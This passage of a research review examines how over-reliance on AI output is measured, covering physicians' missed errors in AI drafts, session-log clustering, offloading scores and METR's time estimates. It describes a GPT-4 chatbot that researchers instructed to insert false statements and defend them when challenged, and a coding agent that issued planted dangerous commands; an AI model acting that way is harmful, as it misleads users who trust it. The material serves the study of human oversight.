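PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives matching figures and adds that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, which is slightly too low to fit the other results. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error, so 15 missed it. At least 13 missed each of the other faulty drafts, so the average should be at least 67.5%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

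For each faulty draft, at least 65% of physicians missed the main error but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited it without fixing that error. This confirms that editing is weak evidence of careful review. The miss rates were similar for all four drafts, although the consequences of the errors ranged from confusion over a name to a child's untreated emergency. But the sample of 20 physicians was too small to reliably detect moderate differences between the errors.

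The results are more reliable for the group than for any individual physician. A physician who corrected two of the four errors had a detection rate of 50%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 85%. To compare its doctors, a hospital would need to show each of them many more errors.

### What the same people would have written alone

A missed error shows that a physician failed to correct the draft, but she might have made the same mistake without it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented detail, all of which occurred naturally. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the cases with omissions, and 21 of these 36 notes (58%) left out the same information as the AI. Some physicians who accepted an incomplete draft would therefore probably have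 left out the same information on their own, perhaps because they did not consider it important.

The invented detail was a record of procedures nobody had performed, including applying a splint. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed it, and only the least experienced left it in. People working alone would hardly ever have invented the same procedures, so leaving them in is a much clearer case of over-reliance. But this is only one error, and it was probably easy to notice for anyone who knew how the patient had been treated.

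An experiment can account for mistakes people would have made anyway by including a group that works without AI drafts. If 65% of physicians missed the signs of a blood clot with a faulty draft and 30% missed them when writing their own reply, the draft would have caused the difference of 35 percentage points. Biro and colleagues had no such group, so their results show how many errors physicians missed, but not how many the AI caused.

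### How often errors appear and how easy they are to see

In the simulation, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors. Errors may be much rarer in practice, and experiments with realistic error rates would then need many more drafts. Across 360 drafts, the 20 physicians in the simulation had 80 chances to catch an error. If only 1% of drafts had contained errors, 80 chances would have required 8,000 drafts.

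People may become more suspicious when they keep finding mistakes, so an experiment with frequent errors could overestimate how many they catch at work. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, rarer errors could be even easier to miss. The results from Anthropic's coding agent are consistent with this, since testers refused a planted dangerous command less often after many harmless requests. *For the record* cites a case where errors were much more common. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Frequent errors may have kept reviewers alert, but speech recognition mistakes can also be easier to spot because they often make no sense.

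Simulations also differ from ordinary work in how people use the drafts. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review every draft, but a doctor with a real inbox can ignore one and write her own reply. In the studies of live use that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between about 12% and 36% of drafts. In one of those studies, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% with little or no editing.

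The simulation's miss rate therefore can't be applied to every draft a hospital generates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and physicians miss two-thirds of the errors in the drafts they use. If they used every draft, about 33 faulty messages would reach patients. If they used 20% of drafts, chosen without regard to quality, about 7 would. That number would be lower if physicians tended to discard the faulty drafts, and higher if faulty drafts seemed especially convincing.

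The detection rate depends as much on how visible an error is as on how often it occurs. Users can seem more careful than they are when the errors are crude, and less careful when the errors are subtle. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot study, more people caught a broken requirement than a contradiction with the source. Reporting results for each error separately shows how much the average depends on which errors the researcher chose. Errors that researchers write may also differ from those a model makes. Reusing the assistant's real mistakes in an experiment would make the test more realistic, but it would leave out any mistakes that the researchers also missed.

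### Telling participants afterwards

Participants who know that a draft contains an error will look for it, so researchers often don't disclose this until the end of the study. They then need to debrief participants, which means explaining which outputs were wrong and giving the correct information. Otherwise, someone could leave believing false medical advice. Before revealing the errors, the researcher can ask what the participant noticed and whether she suspected a test. Missing an error is a different problem from seeing it and leaving it in place, and participants who guessed the purpose of the study may have read more carefully than usual.

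Planting errors in a working product is riskier, because a faulty message might reach a real patient. A hospital would need software that held back any message still containing the planted error. The hospital could tell staff that it will occasionally test them, without saying when, as companies do with fake phishing emails. Staff who expect tests may read every draft more closely. That would be good for patients, but the detection rate would not show how carefully staff read before the tests began.

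## Measures built from whole sessions

A detection rate measures how often people catch planted errors, but not what they were doing when they missed one. To study that, researchers have to record the whole session. Liu and colleagues looked for behavior that was common among people who accepted errors, hoping that software could eventually recognize it in time to warn them. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used recordings to estimate how much work an AI tool had saved each person.

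### Three tasks with a misleading chatbot

Liu and colleagues instructed a chatbot built on GPT-4 to include certain false statements in its answers and to defend them if anyone objected. They then gave the chatbot to 77 participants, who had 15 minutes for each task.

| Task | Planted errors | Way to check | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | Own knowledge | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
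| Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | The article | Share of the 11 errors in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Web search | Share of the 20 errors in the plan |

Each participant ranked items for one setting with the chatbot and for the other without it, so the task also recorded unaided performance. The researchers rescaled the change so that the participant whose ranking worsened least scored 0 and the one whose ranking worsened most scored 1. Suppose one person's items were on average 3 places from the experts' ranking without the chatbot and 4.5 places with it. If changes in the group ranged from −1 to 4, she would score (1.5 + 1)/5 = 0.5. Someone the chatbot didn't affect would score 0.2, so a score above zero does not necessarily mean the chatbot did harm.

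The other two scores depend on how much people wrote. A short summary that covers only three of the altered facts can't score above 3/11, or 0.27, even if its writer believed every word the chatbot produced.

### From browser events to five patterns

After discarding incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 logs for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, to turn the events in each window into 64 numbers. Windows with similar sequences of clicks, scrolling and typing received similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped the similar windows together.

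This produced 154 clusters across the three tasks and six window lengths. Liu and colleagues kept a cluster only if its average over-reliance score in separate test data was within 0.15 of its average in the data used to form it, and the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. Of the 54 clusters that passed, 18 had significantly higher or lower over-reliance than the rest of the data. The researchers then read typical windows from the clusters and described five patterns.

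| Behavior | Task | People | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 32 | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | 22, 13 | Not observed | Scrolled and paused on the task page at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot's answer | Ranking | 25 | Looked at it again for each item | Read it, then ranked several items without looking back |
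| Moving around the page | Summary | 34 | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Clicked on particular places to type and delete |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | 9 | Waited, then wrote and revised a question | Not observed |

The numbers of people come from the paper's table, and its text gives slightly different ones, such as 36 for copying and pasting.

If none of the 54 clusters were related to over-reliance, about three would still differ significantly from the rest at the usual 5% level. Eighteen is well above that, but the 18 clusters are not independent, because the same minute of copying can appear in both a 10-second cluster and a 60-second one. Small clusters could also easily meet the requirement of no significant difference, because a test with little data seldom detects a real difference.

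### One score for every window

Each window was given the participant's score for the whole task. If someone caught ten of the article's eleven errors, every window of her session would have a score of 0.09, including the one in which she pasted the eleventh error without reading it. A careless participant's windows would all have a high score, even those in which she was correcting a mistake. The clusters therefore show what people with high scores tended to do at some point in the session, which may not be what they were doing when they accepted an error. A more direct test would score each error separately and examine the minute in which the participant used it.

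Because each window inherits its session's score, the dataset also looks larger than it is. A 15-minute session contains 891 overlapping ten-second windows, so the 60 trip logs would yield about 53,000 windows but only 60 over-reliance scores. A statistical test that treats the windows as independent will find significant differences too easily.

The design of the tasks partly explains some of the patterns. In the trip task, a person who pastes a paragraph with three false prices has three errors in her plan, so frequent pasting would go with a high score even if everyone read the text equally carefully. The pause before a prompt is harder to interpret. Several of these participants doubted the chatbot and asked sensible follow-up questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, the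 ranking task didn't allow outside sources, so beyond using their own knowledge, participants could only ask the chatbot, which the researchers had told to insist on its answers. With a chatbot that sometimes admits mistakes, the same pause might indicate careful use.

No pattern appeared in all three tasks, and only one, reading the task first, appeared in two. Participants' accounts offer some support for the interpretations. One participant who copied freely reported giving the summary only a "rough review" before using it. But the researchers sorted these accounts into categories they had aligned with the patterns, so the accounts are not an independent check.

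### Why a pattern can't label a person

A real difference between groups may still be of little use for judging an individual. Suppose 20 of 100 users accept many errors, and 60% of those 20 copy heavily, compared with 30% of the other 80. Software that flags heavy copying will flag 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80, so two-thirds of the people it flags don't accept many errors.

The same trace can also come from haste, low motivation or inexperience. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their time limit may have encouraged shortcuts. They had made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish in time. They also write that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

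Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* that a brief description of a model can change such traces. They gave each of 162 people one of six language models and described it accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. When the task was to invent humorous phrases from sets of letters, people who had read an inflated description sent more but shorter messages than those who had read an unflattering one. Their submissions were also closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 compared with 0.17 on a scale based on Levenshtein distance. An analyst with only the logs might have mistaken these differences for traits of the users. On an image-generation task, the descriptions made little consistent difference to how people worked. The quality of the results depended on the model, not its description.

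Prompting users to check something does less harm than labeling them. Liu and colleagues propose that software could highlight names and numbers in text that someone pastes repeatedly, with links to sources. A careful user who is shown these highlights by mistake loses a few seconds. Their proposal to limit how fast some users can scroll would be more annoying, and a manager who used the same patterns to rate employees could do real harm.

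### Estimating the work that AI spared

Padmakumar and colleagues start from a different idea of reliance. Two programmers may end up with similar code although one asked an AI tool for the whole program and the other planned it, asked for small parts and tested each one. The offloading score is meant to capture this difference by estimating how much of the work each person was spared:

offloading score = (m − n) / m.

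Here n is the number of steps in the recorded session, and m is the estimated number of steps the same work would have taken without AI. A step is a piece of work with its own small goal, such as fixing a feature or checking a page in the browser.

To find n, software records every mouse and keyboard action and takes screenshots. It splits the recording where the screen changes noticeably, and language models describe the segments and group them into steps. The researchers used a toolkit from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares people and AI agents on the same tasks. To find m, another language model identifies the steps that involved an AI tool and replaces each with the steps an average person would have taken alone, leaving the other steps unchanged.

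Suppose the insurance company's programmer repairs the payment function in six steps, two of them with an assistant.

| Observed step (invented) | AI involved | Estimated steps without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the bug report | No | 1 |
| Asks for a new version of the function and accepts it | Yes | 3 |
| Tries it on a sample claim | No | 1 |
| Asks for a fix to a failed test and accepts it | Yes | 3 |
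| Runs the tests again | No | 1 |
| Saves the finished version | No | 1 |
| **Total: 6** | **2** | **10** |

Her score is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4, so the assistant saved her an estimated 40% of the steps. The calculation doesn't require an answer key, so it can be used for open-ended work, but the score is the same whether the repaired function is right or wrong.

### A test with 40 developers

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a recipe finder or a timer for work breaks. They could use any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

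| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | .018 |
| Retained AI code, as a share of all code | 0.152 | 0.052 | .072 |
| Self-reported mental demand (7-point scale) | 3.63 | 3.56 | .881 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | .03 |

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the offloading score is more sensitive than the older measures. But the retained share of AI code differed in the same direction and was almost three times as high in the one-hour group. One measure's p-value was below .05 and the other's was slightly above it, which does not establish that one measure is better. It is also unclear how close the two results were, because the paper gives a correlation of 0.17 between the time limit and the share of AI code, which with 40 people would correspond to a p-value of about .29.

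The last row of the table raises a harder question about what the simulation contributed. The share of steps that involved AI also separated the groups, and it requires no estimate of how people would have worked alone. If a is that share and each AI-assisted step expands into k steps on average, then

offloading score = a(k − 1) / [1 + a(k − 1)].

The reported averages imply that k was about 6.0 in the one-hour group and 5.6 in the four-hour group. If k had been 5.8 in both groups, the scores would have been 0.44 and 0.32, close to the actual scores. This rough calculation suggests that most of the difference came from how often people used AI rather than from how much each use saved them.

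The one-hour group also did not use AI more in absolute terms. Its members averaged 17 AI-assisted steps, compared with 18 in the four-hour group. Dividing by the average number of steps (150 and 176) gives shares of 11% and 10%. The gap between 16.4% and 9.7% appears only when each person's share is calculated before averaging, which gives more weight to short sessions with a lot of AI use.

A longer time limit can also lower the score even if the person hands over the same work. If the programmer in the example had time for ten more steps of her own, such as extra tests, n would be 16 and m would be 20. Her score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the assistant would still save her four steps. Whether she now relies on it less depends on whether reliance means the share of the work she hands over or the amount. As Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge, time pressure was the only influence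 on reliance that the experiment varied. The experiment therefore can't show how the score responds to other influences, such as expertise or the consequences of a mistake.

The categories assigned to each use of AI are easier to interpret. People with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% for people with four hours. Those with four hours more often made no visible use of the output (22.8% compared with 15.6%). A language model assigned the categories and agreed with human judges on 81% of a sample.

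### Steps that nobody took

The value of m describes work that never happened, so nobody can check it directly. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to rate replacements for five of their own AI-assisted steps. They agreed that more than 60% of the replacements were a reasonable way to reach the same goal, and disagreed for 15%. In another test, simulated workflows for four short programming tasks resembled real human workflows for the same task more than those for other tasks. These checks show that the simulated work is sensible and on topic. But the score uses only the number of steps, which can be much too high or too low even when the steps are plausible.

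One developer accepted a set of AI changes that made a page fit small screens, and the log recorded this as a single step. The model replaced that step with nine, including running automated tests and writing a description of the change, both of which a hurried developer might have skipped. The nine steps also count equally, though they range from opening some notes to rewriting the layout.

Counting steps gives different results from counting time. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, agents needed 88.3% less time than people and 96.4% fewer actions on tasks that both completed, so people took about 9 times as long but performed about 28 times as many actions. The score also depends on how finely the software divides a session. If it had split each of the programmer's four unaided steps in two, n would be 10, m would be 14 and her score would be 0.29.

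The simulation also assumes an average user. In the same repair, the AI would have saved 25% of the steps for an expert who needed 8 without it and 60% for a beginner who needed 15, but both would receive a score of 0.4. Someone who could not have done the work without AI has no unaided workflow to compare with. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an average user partly because one session provides little evidence of what a particular person can do.

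METR (2026), the research organization that ran the experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, found similar problems when it estimated time instead of steps. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent, which corresponds to offloading scores of 33% to 92%, the share of time AI saved.

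METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on the real gain. It checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates, and the model's were usually higher, in part because staff are faster at their own specialties than a general engineer would be. People also use AI to do things they would otherwise have left undone. Without AI, one employee would not have done 3.5 of eight pieces of work, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time. An estimate of the time AI saved him would therefore include hours he never intended to spend.

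The offloading score can also overstate how much work the assistant saves. Each AI-assisted step expands into at least one human step, so m can't be smaller than n and the score can't be negative, even if the tool makes the work longer. Suppose the programmer gets a useless answer to her request about the failed test and then fixes the problem herself in three steps, bringing n to 9. Expanding both AI-assisted steps gives m = 13 and a score of 0.31. Without the assistant she would have needed ten steps, so it saved her only one step in ten. This bias may matter in practice, because the steps in which developers made no visible use of the AI's output expanded to about the same length as those in which they reused it.

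### Spared work and code that people understand

A high score doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, since the tools are meant to save people work. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore compared the score with how well the developers understood their own programs. Afterwards, each developer answered ten questions about their code, such as how the timer kept track of work and break periods, and a language model graded the answers against the code.

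People with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well (correlation −0.145). With 40 people, a correlation at least this strong would appear more than a third of the time even if there were no relationship. The researchers then set aside 11 people who had moderate to high scores and good understanding, and the correlation among the rest was −0.440. Removing the people who fit a trend least strengthens it. There was some reason to treat them separately, because five of the 11 had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. But this does not explain the good understanding of the other six.

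Padmakumar and colleagues suggest using the trend among the remaining people to set a threshold. Scores above it would count as over-reliance because understanding is likely to be poor. To apply the threshold to a new developer, a company would have to know whether she is one of the people who learn from the tool, but in this experiment the researchers identified that group partly by its good understanding. The time limit could also explain the trend, since developers with one hour had higher scores and less time to get to know their code.

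Interviews with six of the developers showed that some with high scores and poor understanding had not known that their program contained certain features. Both interviewees from the low-score group said they would have used AI more if they had known what it could do, so a low score may reflect unfamiliarity with the tool rather than caution.

### What a recording exposes

To calculate an offloading score, a company would have to record nearly everything an employee does on her screen. If the insurance clerk has a policyholder's medical report open beside the chatbot, a screenshot will include it, even though the policyholder has not agreed to take part in a study. A freelancer's recording may show messages from other clients. Deleting the participant's name doesn't remove this information. Padmakumar and colleagues also sent screenshots to a commercial language model for analysis, which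 an insurer might not be allowed to do with customers' data.

Liu and colleagues told participants that the study would collect their mouse and keyboard input and their conversations with the chatbot. The software joined consecutive keystrokes into readable text, but the clustering used only the number of keys pressed and how long typing lasted. A logger built for clustering could therefore discard the characters at once. An offloading score needs more detail, but a company could have software on the employee's own computer turn the recording into a list of steps, let the employee review the list, and then delete the screenshots.

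Anthropic estimated time savings by having its model Claude read 100,000 conversations from the company's chatbot, through a system designed to protect privacy, and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. The company published the results for groups of tasks. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and put the saving at about 80%. But the conversations don't show how long people spent checking or improving the answers elsewhere, so the real saving was probably smaller.

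### What happens outside the recording

Even detailed logs have similar gaps. In Liu and colleagues' trip task, the obvious way to catch an error was to search the web. The extension noted when a participant left the chatbot's tab, but it recorded detailed events only on the task page and the chatbot's page, so it missed most of the behavior that would have distinguished people who checked a price from people who took a break. Baumann and colleagues compared how long developers took per 100 lines of code with different amounts of AI help, and they caution that their session logs leave out coding done before and after the session.

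Some analysts use assumptions to estimate what logs leave out. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimates the human effort behind 483 messages to coding agents, although the logs don't cover all the thinking, preparation and reading that people did elsewhere. It calculates reading time from the length of the latest response, an assumed share that the person read and an assumed reading speed. The result can't show whether someone studied a response or skimmed it, which researchers studying reliance often need to know.

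METR counted a ten-minute period as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Suppose a programmer works with an agent from 10:00 to 11:00 and sends messages at 10:02, 10:27 and 10:51. This method records 30 minutes. If the task would have taken three hours without AI, she appears to have worked six times as fast, although she actually worked three times as fast. She may have spent the uncounted half hour reading the agent's code, so the most careful users could appear to save the most time.

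Session logs usually leave out work done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings that take as long as ever. Her coding logs would show that AI saved her 75% of the time, but the saving over the whole day was 60%.
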